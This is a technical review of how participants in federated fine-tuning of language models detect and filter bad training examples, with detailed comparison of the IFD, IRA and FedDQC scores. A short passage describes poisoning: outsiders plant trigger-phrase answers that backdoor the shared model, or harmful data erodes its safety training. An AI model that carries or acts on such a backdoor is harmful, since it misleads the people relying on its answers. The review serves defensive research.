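# Selecting Training Data for Collaborative Fine-Tuning of Language Models When Some of It Is Bad

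## Training one model on data that cannot be pooled, and how bad data gets in

Collaborative fine-tuning adapts one language model to a task using training data that several organisations or devices hold and do not share. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned general language from a very large body of text. The examples used for it usually pair a question or instruction with the response the model should give. Each participant trains the model on its own examples and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. This suits hospitals, banks and phone owners, who may have useful text but cannot or will not hand it over. It also makes quality control hard, because no one can read all the data and remove the bad part.

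Twenty hospitals might want to train a model that answers medical questions without merging their files. *Enhancing Data Quality in Federated Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) simulated roughly this case. It drew 16,000 examples from two public medical collections, one of which consists of flashcards, divided them among twenty participants, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (Luo, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists privacy, bandwidth and storage as reasons why many data owners cannot or will not centralise their private data.

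### One round of federated learning

Federated learning trains the shared model in repeated rounds. The standard procedure is federated averaging, or FedAvg, and Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models*, set out its steps. The server sends the current model parameters (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) to the hospitals. Each hospital trains that copy on its own examples for a while, adjusting the parameters to make the correct responses more probable. It then returns the adjusted parameters, and the server averages what comes back. If hospital 1 holds n₁ examples and returns parameters θ₁, and so on up to hospital 20, and N is the total number of examples, the new shared model is

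θ′ = (n₁/N) θ₁ + (n₂/N) θ₂ + … + (n₂₀/N) θ₂₀

The server sends out θ′ and the next round begins. The twenty-participant simulation ran for 300 rounds, with each participant taking ten training steps per round. Taking several steps locally reduces communication, but Luo and colleagues point out that it also lets the copies drift apart, and that they drift further when the participants' data differ.

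This average weights each participant by its number of examples, regardless of their quality. If three hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 examples, their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the largest hospital exported its records with a faulty script, the faulty data account for 60% of the average. In many systems, only some participants train in each round, which can increase a bad dataset's weight in the rounds it joins. *FedDQC* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a study of data quality in this setting, used five participants, with two picked at random each round. If those two hold equal amounts of data and one dataset is bad, it gets half the weight in that round.

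### Adapters and one-off merging

Sending a complete language model back and forth hundreds of times is impractical, and so is training all of it on a hospital's own machines. Most of the work on data selection therefore uses LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves each large weight matrix W of the original model fixed and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the model computes with

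W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter, in which B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, contains 131,072, less than 1% as many. Participants send only these adapters.

Averaging adapters is not quite the same as averaging models, though, because each participant's learned change is the product BA, and the average of several products generally differs from the product of the averages. In an extreme case, one hospital returns B and A, and another returns −B and −A. Both have learned the same change, since the minus signs cancel in the product, but averaging the matrices separately gives zero, so the change is lost. Hospitals that start each round from the same adapter will seldom end up so far apart, but some error remains. Guo and colleagues describe a method, FLoRA, that avoids this error by stacking the adapters instead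 of averaging them.

Model merging dispenses with the rounds. Each participant fine-tunes its copy to the end, and the server combines the finished copies once. Zhao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *CLUES*, a data-selection method with the same first author as the twenty-participant study, treat merging as federated learning with a single round of communication and test both. One of their merging rules multiplies each participant's matrices by the square root of its weight before adding them up:

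A = √w₁ A₁ + √w₂ A₂ and B = √w₁ B₁ + √w₂ B₂

Multiplying out BA gives the intended weighted sum, w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂, plus an extra term, √(w₁w₂)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁), that mixes one participant's B with the other's A. The main experiments instead use TIES, which drops redundant parameters, chooses a sign for each remaining parameter where the participants disagree, and averages only the values with that sign.

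Merging can work better than federated training. On a medical test in six languages, with clean data and the open model Mistral 7B, the merged model scored 0.540 and the federated one 0.455 on a scale from 0 to 1. The merging rule also mattered a lot. In one comparison, a model built from selected data with simple linear merging did worse than one built from unselected, partly corrupted data with TIES. A poor final model is therefore weak evidence of bad data, because the problem may be how the models were combined.

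### What reaches the server

At the end of a round, the server has a set of adapters and the example counts that the hospitals reported. Its operator can compare the adapters and test the averaged model on questions, but cannot read the examples or verify the counts. The operator also cannot easily tell which of a hospital's examples changed a given weight, because an adapter accumulates many small updates from many examples. Participants send slightly more in some designs, such as *CLUES*, where they also report a quality score for each example.

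Keeping the data separate rules out most of the usual ways of cleaning it. Deduplication compares each example with the rest of the collection, so it cannot find copies held at different hospitals. Having a powerful commercial model grade every example means sending patient records to a third party. Other methods leave examples out, retrain the model and measure what changed, which requires the whole dataset and far more computing power than a participant is likely to have. Du and colleagues raise the privacy and computing objections, and add that many filters for instruction data assume the examples are basically correct and look only for the most informative ones. Such filters are of little use against wrong answers.

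Some filters work on one example at a time, so a hospital can run them on its own premises. A perplexity filter, for example, scores text by how improbable it is under a language model. But a hospital that sees only its own scores cannot tell whether its worst-scoring tenth is bad by general standards or just the weakest part of an excellent collection.

The same obstacle affects simpler models that sort inputs into labelled categories. *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (2025) observes that careful annotation is expensive and poorly rewarded, so ensuring clean labels everywhere is nearly impossible. The privacy rule that protects the data also prevents the server from inspecting those labels.

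### Where bad data comes from

Most bad examples are probably accidents. In the twenty-participant study, Zhao and colleagues describe three defects that they consider common in real text and explain how to produce each one. "Cut" imitates a word limit by keeping only the first 100 tokens of an answer (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes). One multiple-choice answer explains the solution correctly but stops in the middle of a textbook reference, just before the line stating that option B is correct. "Deletion" removes some tokens to imitate missing terminology. An answer about the risks of vitamin C becomes "intake can lead a number of risks, the of calcium oxalate stones". "Exchange" swaps the answers to two questions, so that a question about the drug for pulmonary hypertension receives an otherwise good sentence about plasma cells in multiple myeloma.

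Another type of bad data is noise, meaning random characters or words, as when a bad scan turns "blocks the receptor" into "bl0cks teh rec#ptor". *CLUES* also includes a variant specific to multilingual data, such as a Spanish question about skin receptors paired with a Russian answer about radiation damage.

Du and colleagues chose swapped answers for their main experiments because swapping changes only which answer is paired with which question. The collection still contains every original question and answer, so a filter that judges each answer on its own cannot detect the error.

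Harmful content can also get in without anyone planting it. *FedDetox* (2026) calls this "unintended data poisoning" and gives the example of ordinary emails whose emotional content acts as toxic training material when phones help to train a small shared model. The text may be an accurate record of what somebody wrote, with nothing truncated or mismatched, but training on it can undo the model's earlier safety training, which taught it to refuse certain requests. *FedDetox* considers existing dedicated safety models, such as Llama Guard, too large to screen the messages on these devices.

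With poisoned examples, someone did intend harm, but not the participant who holds them. An outsider might post doctored medical answers on a public forum, each containing an odd phrase, and a hospital might collect them in good faith along with thousands of sound ones. After training, the model may behave normally until the phrase appears, then give the answer the outsider wanted. This planted link between the phrase and the answer is called a backdoor. The hospital is also a victim, so it has good reason to help remove the examples if it can find them.

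A dishonest participant may write harmful examples itself, pad its dataset with junk to look like a large contributor, or return an adapter it did not train on real data. It may also misreport its number of examples, which is used directly to set the weights in the average.

The source of a bad example can't always be identified from its text. A swapped answer could come from a faulty export script or from a saboteur, and the two examples would look identical. The four sources also differ in who knows about the problem and who would help fix it, which matters at least as much as the example's wording when choosing a defence.

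### How much ordinary defects lower performance

Most measurements in this area concern accidental defects, which are easy to create in known amounts. Du and colleagues swapped answers in four datasets until half the examples in each were wrong. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA for 100 rounds of plain federated averaging, using about 8,000 examples per dataset spread over five participants.

On PubMedQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about medical research, accuracy fell from 0.750 with clean data to 0.681 with corrupted data. On AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems, it fell from 0.299 to 0.205. AQUA-RAT problems have five answer options, so the model trained on corrupted data was about as accurate as guessing. On FiQA, a set of open-ended financial questions, GPT-4 compared answers from the model trained on half-swapped data with answers from the model trained on clean data. The model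 trained on half-swapped data won 26.6% of the comparisons, excluding ties.

The fourth dataset, Mol-Instructions, contains open questions about molecules, and its BERTScore barely changed, from 0.812 to 0.809. BERTScore measures how similar a response is to a reference answer. A fluent but false answer on the right subject can closely resemble the reference, so the small change is weak evidence that wrong answers are harmless in chemistry.

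The type of defect matters too. In a further comparison on PubMedQA, Du and colleagues corrupted half the data in different ways:

| Defect in half of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.757 |
| Noise | 0.734 |
| Cut | 0.730 |
| Substitution | 0.720 |
| Mixture of types | 0.700 |
| Deletion | 0.691 |
| Swapped answers | 0.681 |

The clean-data figure is 0.757 here and 0.750 in the main results, so gaps smaller than about 0.01, such as the one between noise and cut, mean little. The gap between these two and swapped answers is large enough to take seriously, which makes sense because a model can still learn something true from a shortened answer, while a swapped one teaches it to ignore the question.

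Du and colleagues varied the share of good examples from 0.5 to 1.0 on four datasets and found that plain federated averaging performed worse on all of them as the share fell. *Data Quality Control in Federated Instruction-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), the first version of the same study, describes performance as proportional to the good share. That seems too strong, because reducing the share from 1.0 to 0.5 lowered the score by about 9% of its clean value on PubMedQA, 31% on AQUA-RAT and less than 1% on Mol-Instructions. These rates differ too much to predict the loss on another dataset.

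In *CLUES*, Zhao and colleagues ran a similar sweep in the opposite direction, raising the share of bad examples at every participant from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, loss on held-out data increased, meaning the model predicted the correct answers less well, and training became less stable. Task scores fell as the bad share went from 0% to 60%.

They also tested a fixed mixture of medical training questions, 40% of which had defects, and had GPT-4 grade 200 answers from 0 to 1. Mistral 7B scored 0.165 when trained on the original clean data and 0.085 when trained on the mixture. Training it only on the good examples left in the mixture gave 0.160, so the bad examples clearly caused the drop. Llama 2 7B fell further, from 0.265 to about 0.09, but training on the remaining good examples raised its score only to 0.099. Either the missing 40% of good examples mattered a great deal to that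 model, or the grading is unsteady at such low scores. The losses were far smaller in the multilingual test with federated training. Mistral fell from 0.455 to 0.420, and Llama 2 fell from 0.450 to 0.440, a difference of two full marks over 200 answers.

In the twenty-participant study, bad data caused moderate losses. When the defects were evenly distributed, the model scored 0.411 under GPT-4 grading, against 0.455 for a model trained only on the good examples. The gap was wider on multiple-choice medical exams, at 0.348 against 0.440. The amount of corruption is unclear because the paper gives it as both 3,200 examples and 40% of the data, but 3,200 is only 20% of the 16,000 examples.

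The damage from bad data also depends on how the server combines updates. Du and colleagues repeated the PubMedQA test with several alternatives to plain averaging. With FedAdagrad, which adjusts the size of the server's step for each parameter, half-swapped data lowered accuracy only from 0.717 to 0.709. FedAdagrad scored lower than plain averaging on clean data but higher on the half-swapped data. This makes it useful to an operator who suspects bad data but cannot look for it. FedAdam, a closely related method, lost about 0.05 and started from a much lower score.

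There is good evidence that ordinary defects do harm, but little evidence of how much. The models all date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters. The defects are artificial, and in the main experiments they affect 40% or 50% of the data, probably more than a reasonably careful hospital would have. The experiments do not show whether a much stronger model would be harmed if 5% of the answers in its training data were truncated.

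### Unequal quality and different subjects

The experiments so far have mostly spread bad data evenly across participants, which is convenient but unlikely in practice. For example, one hospital might employ people to check its records while another does not. When participants hold different proportions of bad data, this is called quality heterogeneity. In *CLUES*, Zhao and colleagues reproduced it with four participants, each holding 2,000 financial questions. The proportions of bad data were 80%, 20%, 10% and 50%. In the twenty-participant study, they tried a harsher version, in which half of the participants had 70% bad data and the other half had 90%.

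Telling every participant to discard the same fraction of their data fails under these conditions, because a fraction large enough to remove the bad data from the worst collection also discards much of the good data in the best one.

Differences in data quality between participants also disrupt training. Du and colleagues compared five participants' local models at round 50 and found that they were less alike when data quality differed, with the model trained on the worst data differing most from the others. They also split PubMedQA among five participants with four degrees of unevenness. Half-swapped data lowered accuracy by 0.073 to 0.088 in these splits, slightly more than the 0.069 in the even split.

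Domain heterogeneity makes it hard for the server's operator to find bad data by looking for the participant whose adapter is unlike the others. Participants often work in different subjects or languages, and what counts as a good example differs between them. In the multilingual part of *CLUES*, six participants each hold medical questions in one language. Some correct answers in the Chinese collection are just a measurement with a short justification, while a good answer in another collection may be a long paragraph of clinical reasoning. A hospital that treats rare diseases, or the only one that writes in Spanish, will return an unusual adapter because its data are unusual. That adapter can look much like one trained on bad data, even though the hospital's examples may be the ones the shared model most needs.

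Reading the examples would usually show whether they are bad, but only the participants can read them. A hospital with truncated answers will gladly run a good filter if someone supplies one. A hospital that has unknowingly collected poisoned examples will run it too, though the filter may not recognise them. A participant that wrote the bad examples itself can skip the filter and report that everything passed. Moving the check to the server removes the need to trust the participants' reports, but the server has only adapters and numbers to check, not the text. Any method of selecting data in this setting should therefore be judged first on who runs the filter and whether there is good reason to trust that party to run it, and only then on its accuracy.

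## Scoring examples by how well the answer fits the question

A hospital can look for bad examples in its own data using the language model the server has sent it. The model gives every token of an answer a probability, and a correct answer should become more probable when the question comes before it. Most of the scores that researchers have tried in this setting measure that change. A participant can compute them without an outside grader.

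### Two losses per example

The loss of a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 1 has a loss of 0, and a token with probability 0.09 has a loss of about 2.4. For an answer A with tokens a₁ to aₜ, the average loss without the question is

L(A) = −(1/t) [log p(a₁) + log p(a₂ | a₁) + … + log p(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁)]

Putting the question Q in front and averaging over the same answer tokens gives a second number, L(A|Q).

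Perplexity is the exponential of an average loss, PPL = exp(L). A loss of 2.4 gives a perplexity of 11, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among eleven equally likely tokens. One can compute perplexity for the answer alone, for the answer given the question, or for both as one text. The choice matters because the perplexity of an answer alone cannot reveal whether it was swapped with another question's answer.

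The conditional-probability ratio, which Zhao and colleagues used in the twenty-participant study, divides the average log probability of the answer given the question by its average log probability alone. Both numbers are negative, so the signs cancel and the ratio is

L(A|Q) / L(A)

This is the same quantity as instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which *From Quantity to Quality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had introduced for data that one party holds. A value of 0.5 means the question halves the loss. At 1 the question makes no difference, and above 1 it makes the answer less probable. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the perplexities, PPL(A|Q) / PPL(A), which equals exp(L(A|Q) − L(A)). Later papers call either ratio IFD.

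Instruction-response alignment, or IRA, is the score in FedDQC, the method of Du and colleagues. It subtracts where IFD divides:

IRA = L(A) − L(A|Q)

To compute the in-context-learning score, Zhao and colleagues put several example pairs before the new question and measure the loss on the new answer. A low loss suggests that the answer is of the same kind as those in the examples. NUGGETS, a related method, instead uses the new question and answer as the demonstration and checks whether the model then does better on a fixed set of other tasks.

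Some invented losses show how the scores behave:

| Answer | Loss without question | Loss with question | Perplexity with question | IFD (losses) | IFD (perplexities) | IRA per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Swapped | 2.4 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 1.04 | 1.11 | −0.10 |
| Stock | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Truncated | 2.4 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 1.15 |

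The swapped answer is still as predictable on its own, but the question no longer helps predict it, so both ratios rise above 1 and the difference falls below 0. The loss ratio is above 1 exactly when the difference is below 0, but the two can rank examples differently. A second stock answer with a loss of 0.8 without the question and 0.3 with it has a loss ratio of 0.375, which appears better than the matching pair's, but a difference of only 0.5. The loss ratio favours answers that were already predictable without the question, while the perplexity ratio does not, because it equals exp(−IRA) and so ranks examples in exactly the reverse order of per-token IRA.

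Perplexity alone puts the stock answer first. A sentence such as "please consult your doctor" is probable after almost any medical question.

Truncating an answer hardly changes its score. The model computes each token's probability from the tokens before it, so cutting off the end of an answer leaves the loss of every remaining token unchanged. The average losses change only because they no longer include the missing tokens, and any threshold strict enough to remove the truncated answer would also remove many sound ones.

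These scores measure how well an answer fits the question, not whether it is true. Suppose an answer explains a multiple-choice question correctly for sixty tokens and then names option B instead of the correct option C. Even if that token's loss rises by 3, the average loss rises by only 0.05.

### Sums, averages and long answers

The formula for IRA printed by Du and colleagues sums over tokens instead of averaging. The sum equals log p(A|Q) − log p(A), the pointwise mutual information of question and answer, which is a standard measure of how strongly two pieces of text are associated. But it grows with length. A matching answer of 40 tokens that gains 1.2 per token scores 48, while a stock answer of 300 tokens that gains 0.2 per token scores 60. A filter that used the printed formula would therefore favour long answers, even when they fit the question less well.

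The published scores for individual examples look like averages over tokens, though, and range from −0.63 to 4.08. The financial answer "The balance is the amount due" scores 3.16, which puts it in the top 1% of a collection whose answers average about 256 tokens. If the scores were sums, an average-length answer could beat that by gaining 0.013 per token. The code probably averages, so anyone rebuilding the method should do the same to get matching results.

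Averaging has its own bias toward short answers that repeat the question, because copying makes most of their tokens easy to predict. Two of the top-scoring examples show this. One question asks how long after the start of a process a coefficient reaches its first maximum, and the answer, which scores 3.95, repeats the question almost word for word and adds "8 hours". Another answer, which scores 4.08, uses abbreviations to confirm the statement in the question. Both answers are correct, but it is less clear that they are the best examples to learn from.

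### The 2024 comparison

Zhao and colleagues were the first to compare such scores in this setting, in a twenty-participant study of Llama 2 7B in which 40% of the medical examples counted as damaged. Their comparison is now mostly of historical interest. Each participant scored its data once, before training, and dropped whatever fell below a cut-off that the server computed from ten trusted examples. The fourth filter they tested, DataInf, uses gradients to estimate how an example affects the loss on trusted data.

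Each cell below gives, in order, the GPT-4 grade (0 to 1), the average accuracy on medical exams, and the score (−5 to 5) from a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer. In the uneven split, the share of bad data varies randomly between participants. The harsh split is the version with 70% and 90%.

| Filter | Pooled data | Even split | Uneven split | Harsh split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
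| None | 0.389 / 0.398 / −0.89 | 0.411 / 0.348 / −0.83 | 0.392 / 0.396 / −0.87 | 0.399 / 0.399 / −0.94 |
| Clean-data baseline | 0.436 / 0.442 / −0.63 | 0.455 / 0.440 / −0.79 | 0.401 / 0.417 / −0.75 | 0.418 / 0.413 / −0.86 |
| Perplexity | 0.430 / 0.399 / −0.84 | 0.392 / 0.362 / −0.92 | 0.414 / 0.374 / −0.91 | 0.389 / 0.199 / −0.87 |
| Probability ratio | 0.441 / 0.445 / −0.75 | 0.420 / 0.443 / −0.86 | 0.419 / 0.444 / −0.87 | 0.427 / 0.414 / −0.78 |
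| DataInf | 0.381 / 0.412 / −0.74 | 0.411 / 0.373 / −0.47 | 0.398 / 0.423 / −0.66 | 0.381 / 0.424 / −0.98 |
| In-context score | 0.438 / 0.446 / −0.68 | 0.418 / 0.437 / −0.86 | 0.435 / 0.448 / −0.84 | 0.341 / 0.426 / −0.85 |

The probability ratio is the most consistent of the four. It beat no filtering on both the GPT-4 grade and the exams in every column. In the even split, it raised exam accuracy from 0.348 to 0.443 but raised the GPT-4 grade by only 0.009, less than two marks over 200 answers, and the reward model scored the unfiltered version slightly higher. The in-context score did about as well except in the harsh split, where its GPT-4 grade fell to 0.341.

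Filtering by perplexity did worse than using no filter in both splits, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that their scores "consistently outperform" training on the damaged data. In the even split it scored 0.392, against 0.411 without any filter, and in the harsh split it halved exam accuracy to 0.199. Most of those exams offer four options, so that is worse than guessing, and the model may have stopped giving answers in a usable form.

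The printed formulas can also mislead anyone who reuses them. The stated rule is to drop examples with low scores, but with the ratio as printed, this drops the matching pair (0.50) and keeps the swapped answer (1.04). The sentence introducing the formula gives the two quantities in the opposite order, which produces scores of 2.0 and 0.96, and the rule then works. The filter clearly helped, so the code presumably used that order. The perplexity results were poor, so they don't support the same inference. Dropping examples with low perplexity would discard the most predictable text. That mistake would explain the poor results, but so would a weak criterion, so the experiment does not settle how good perplexity filtering can be.

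### How FedDQC works

Du and colleagues combine the IRA score with a training order and with repeated scoring. Training runs in K stages that share the rounds equally. At the start of each stage, every participant scores its remaining examples with the current shared model, sets aside those below a cut-off λ that applies to everyone, and sorts the rest from high to low. It then splits the sorted list into as many equal parts as there are stages left, and only the top part takes part in that stage's federated rounds. (The text gives the number of parts as K − k at stage k, which would be zero at the end. The subsets listed in the algorithm imply K − k + 1.)

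Suppose a hospital has 1,600 examples to use over three stages, and 900 pass the cut-off at first. The model trains on the best 300 for a third of the rounds, and those examples then leave the pool. The hospital uses the updated model to score the other 1,300, including the 700 that failed. If 800 now pass, the model trains on the best 400 in the second stage. The hospital then scores the remaining 900 again, and the model trains on all that pass in the last stage. An example that fails early can therefore be used later, which matters for the argument about difficult examples below. The participants exchange adapters with the server as usual and don't need to send it their scores.

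Scoring takes little compute because it only requires running the model on each example, with and without the question, and no gradients. On PubMedQA it took about 1% of the 300.6 minutes that ordinary federated training needed, roughly one minute more than perplexity scoring. DataInf took about 150 times as long, or more than seven hours, which is longer than the training. It is unclear whether the 1% covers one scoring pass or all of them, but if it covers only one, three full passes would take about 3%.

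A weak device might be able to use a smaller model for scoring. In *Superfiltering*, Li and colleagues computed IFD with GPT-2, a model of 124 million parameters, about twenty times as fast as with Llama 2 7B. Across three instruction collections, the two models' rankings had correlations between 0.68 and 0.80, but their top-5% selections shared only 24% to 42% of their examples. The smaller model is probably good enough for removing the worst data, but less so for picking the best few examples.

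### What the experiments found

On PubMedQA with half the answers swapped, FedDQC raised accuracy from 0.681 to 0.751, essentially matching the 0.750 reached with clean data. The result was similar with twenty participants, where accuracy rose from 0.691 to 0.743, compared with 0.741 for clean data. Du and colleagues adjusted the cut-offs so that every filter kept the same number of examples, and they trained the models for the same number of rounds, so the comparison between filters is reasonably fair.

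Fed-WildChat is more realistic but harder to interpret. It consists of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, with no defects deliberately added. Its makers divided the conversations among participants by the users' IP addresses. Du and colleagues trained models on the 70% of the data that each filter kept, then tested them on MT-Bench, a conversation test that a stronger model grades out of 10. Training on everything scored 4.475. FedDQC did best with 4.780, followed by IFD with 4.600 and perplexity with 4.525, while DataInf and NUGGETS, at 4.443, did slightly worse than no filter. These results suggest that a fair amount of ordinary chat data is better left out. But the conversations have no quality labels, so we can't tell whether the discarded ones were wrong, dull or merely difficult.

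The pattern across defects fits the arithmetic of the two losses fairly well. These are PubMedQA accuracies with half the examples damaged:

| Defect | No filter | Perplexity | IFD | FedDQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped answers | 0.681 | 0.703 | 0.714 | 0.751 |
| Deletion | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.718 | 0.710 |
| Mixture of types | 0.700 | 0.644 | 0.689 | 0.731 |
| Substitution | 0.720 | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.739 |
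| Cut | 0.730 | 0.694 | 0.698 | 0.741 |
| Noise | 0.734 | 0.727 | 0.716 | 0.737 |

FedDQC gained 0.070 on swapped answers but only 0.011 on truncated ones. Filtering by perplexity or IFD made results worse on truncated answers, probably because it removed sound examples and kept truncated ones. Deleting words makes a text improbable with or without its question, so part of the damage cancels when IRA, the score FedDQC uses, subtracts one loss from the other. Perplexity involves no subtraction, and it did better than FedDQC on text with deleted words. Perplexity is therefore the better choice for a participant that knows its export script loses words, and IRA is better for one that suspects mismatched records.

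Du and colleagues also write that FedDQC beats plain averaging when all the data are good. But in their comparison of defects, FedDQC scores lower than plain averaging on clean PubMedQA data, 0.750 against 0.757. The difference is small either way, so filtering a clean collection seems to do little harm.

### How much of the gain comes from the order

FedDQC changes which examples the model trains on and also when. Du and colleagues separated the two by training on the filtered data in random order and in both sorted orders:

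| Filter and order | PubMedQA | AQUA-RAT | Mol-Instructions | FiQA win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, random | 0.681 | 0.205 | 0.809 | 0.266 |
| DataInf, random | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.811 | 0.457 or 0.565 |
| IRA, random | 0.725 | 0.252 | 0.817 | 0.690 |
| IRA, low to high | 0.718 | 0.197 | 0.803 | 0.432 |
| IRA, high to low | 0.751 | 0.290 | 0.819 | 0.721 |

(Two tables in the paper disagree about DataInf on FiQA and appear to have exchanged its figure with that of NUGGETS.)

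In random order, IRA filtering scored 0.725 on PubMedQA and DataInf scored 0.728, so IRA was no better as a filter there, and its main advantage over DataInf is that it needs less computation. The remaining 0.026 of IRA's gain came from ordering the examples from high to low, possibly together with rescoring, because the high-to-low results are for the complete method. On AQUA-RAT, the ordering added 0.038, or about nine of the 245 test questions. On FiQA, nearly all of the gain came from the filter.

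The tie on PubMedQA is more surprising given a separate count of the good examples each method kept. From data that were 50% good, IRA selected a set that was 93% good, while DataInf's selection was still 50% good, no better than a random draw. Du and colleagues do not state which damaged collection the count covers. If it is the one that produced the tie, the share of good examples in a selection poorly predicts how well the resulting model does.

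They explain the ordering effect by analogy with teaching, where a student begins with basic material and moves on to harder problems. The effect may instead come from their learning rate, which sets the size of each training step and falls along a cosine curve from 0.0001 in the first round to 0.000001 in the last. With three equal stages, the first stage accounts for about 60% of the total step size, the second for 33% and the third for 6%. Training from high to low scores therefore gives the best-scoring examples about ten times the weight of the worst-scoring ones that passed the filter. Reversing the order gives the greater weight to the worst-scoring examples, which would explain why low-to-high training did worse than random order on all four datasets. A run with a constant learning rate would distinguish between the two explanations.

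Sorted training has not worked reliably elsewhere. Du and colleagues trained on data filtered by IFD, which uses the same two losses as IRA, and easy-to-hard order beat random order on only one of the four datasets. *Teaching According to Talents! Instruction Tuning LLMs with Competence-Aware Curriculum Learning* (2025) compared a fixed sequence with random shuffling on centralised data, and the fixed sequence had the lower average score, 35.32 against 36.49. The paper's proposed method also orders the data, but it chooses the next group of examples during training according to the model's current perplexity, which is closer to FedDQC's rescoring than to sorting the data once.

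### Easy examples and useful ones

A high IRA score means that the question already makes the answer easy to predict. Du and colleagues confirm that high-scoring examples produce smaller gradients, so the model changes less when it trains on them. The filter may therefore keep examples of what the model can nearly do already and discard examples of what it most needs to learn.

The original work on IFD lends some support to this worry, because it recommends keeping the opposite end of the scale. Li and colleagues discarded examples scoring above 1 as mismatched, then kept those with the *highest* scores below 1, where the question helped least in predicting the answer. They trained a model on 5% of Alpaca, a collection of 52,002 machine-written instructions, and it beat the model trained on the full collection. Human judges preferred its answers on 49 of 100 instructions and the other model's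 on 26. Training on examples with low IFD, roughly those that IRA ranks first, produced the worst models in the comparison, below even those trained on a random selection. These low-scoring examples were mostly requests to rewrite or edit a sentence, while the high-scoring ones asked for stories, essays and explanations.

The two results are compatible because the datasets differ: half the answers in one had been swapped, while Alpaca, despite its faults, is mostly correct. In a mostly correct collection, the examples that score just below 1 are demanding ones. In a half-swapped collection, many wrong answers can easily score there too, because a question about one disease still makes a medical answer about another somewhat more probable. Du and colleagues found that only 70% of the data IFD kept were good. A hospital should therefore start with the easy examples if its records are unreliable,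 but probably not if they are clean.

Recent work on centralised data mostly tries to avoid both ends:

- *Quality over Quantity* (2026), on code for circuit design, removes everything with an IFD of 1 or more, after a separate check that the code works.
- *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) makes the same cut and then keeps the hardest tenth of what is left, about 1.75 million examples.
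- A rule that *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) uses as a baseline keeps the examples around the median perplexity, on the view that the most improbable ones may contain errors and the most probable ones teach little.

The separate correctness check is the detail most worth copying, because it lets the filter favour hard examples without also favouring wrong ones. Correctness is easy to check for code and hard to check for medical advice.

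FedDQC's own experiments support the objection in part. Du and colleagues trained separately on high-scoring and low-scoring data, and the high-scoring data gave better results on all four datasets, but on PubMedQA only by 0.730 to 0.723. On AQUA-RAT, training on the high-scoring data alone reached 0.256, against 0.299 for the full clean data, so the low-scoring data evidently contributed something. A correct answer about predicting liver damage from blood tests scored −0.61, about as low as a sentence on soybean genes that was paired with a question about system invariants. Du and colleagues attribute the correct answer's low score to the long and complicated input, which made it hard for the model to connect the question and the answer. Such questions are presumably common in a specialist hospital.

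They reply that rescoring can bring back a hard example that fails at the start, because the model gets better at telling difficult but valuable examples from noise as it trains. This is plausible but answers only part of the objection. The algorithm does allow examples to return, and in their plots of 8,000 medical examples, a fine-tuned model's scores separate good from bad more clearly than the original model's. But they do not report how many hard, correct examples came back, or how many swapped ones came back with them, and they do not test the method without rescoring. The model also uses very small step sizes when it trains on an example that returns for the last stage.

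Training the scoring model on bad examples can make its scores less reliable. *FedRG* (2026), on federated learning with wrong labels, points out that models eventually memorise mislabelled examples. The loss on these examples then falls until a filter accepts them as good, while hard but correct examples keep a high loss and are rejected. FedDQC avoids the most direct form of this problem because examples leave the pool after training, so the model never rescores them. The version of IFD that Du and colleagues tested is more exposed because they first trained the scoring model for 20 rounds on the mixed data. This may be one reason why IFD did worse than IRA, although both use the same two losses.

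### What newer work adds

Averaging a score over a whole answer can hide how much the question affects it, because many tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, are equally predictable with or without the question. *T-SHIRT* (2025) presents two examples with nearly identical IFD whose scores differ markedly when the calculation focuses on the tokens that the question affects.

In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) sorted two large instruction collections by each of four simple measures, cut each list into thirds with equal numbers of tokens, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on each third. The best predictor of low perplexity on held-out data was the length of the answer divided by the length of the prompt. They also measured alignment between prompt and answer by comparing the two texts' embeddings (lists of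 numbers that represent meaning). Alignment looked useful in one collection. In the other, FLAN, the middle third by alignment did best, but it contained 49% of the examples with the highest length ratio. Once they removed those examples, the middle third lost its advantage.

Their alignment measure is not IRA, and they ran each experiment once, on data without planted errors. So the result does not imply that a length ratio would catch a swapped answer, and a length ratio plainly wouldn't catch one of typical length. But the result does suggest an easy check that the FedDQC experiments lack, which is to compare any fit score that helps with a filter that uses only length. This check is especially useful because it is unclear whether the printed formula uses sums or averages.

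*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) updates in-context scoring by using each candidate as a demonstration and measuring how far it lowers the IFD of related examples. Han and Huang compared models trained on a selected 10% of the data with models trained on all of it, on a scale where 1 is a draw. Over two newer base models and two collections, their method scored between 1.17 and 1.31, plain IFD between 1.19 and 1.29, and NUGGETS between 1.13 and 1.25. Plain IFD, a ratio of two losses, is therefore still hard to beat after three years on data that are mostly sound. The hardest tenth by IFD and the most helpful tenth by their own measure shared 10.1% of their examples in one collection and 14.4% in the other. Two random tenths would share 10% on average, so an example's difficulty for the model barely predicts whether it is among the most helpful to others.

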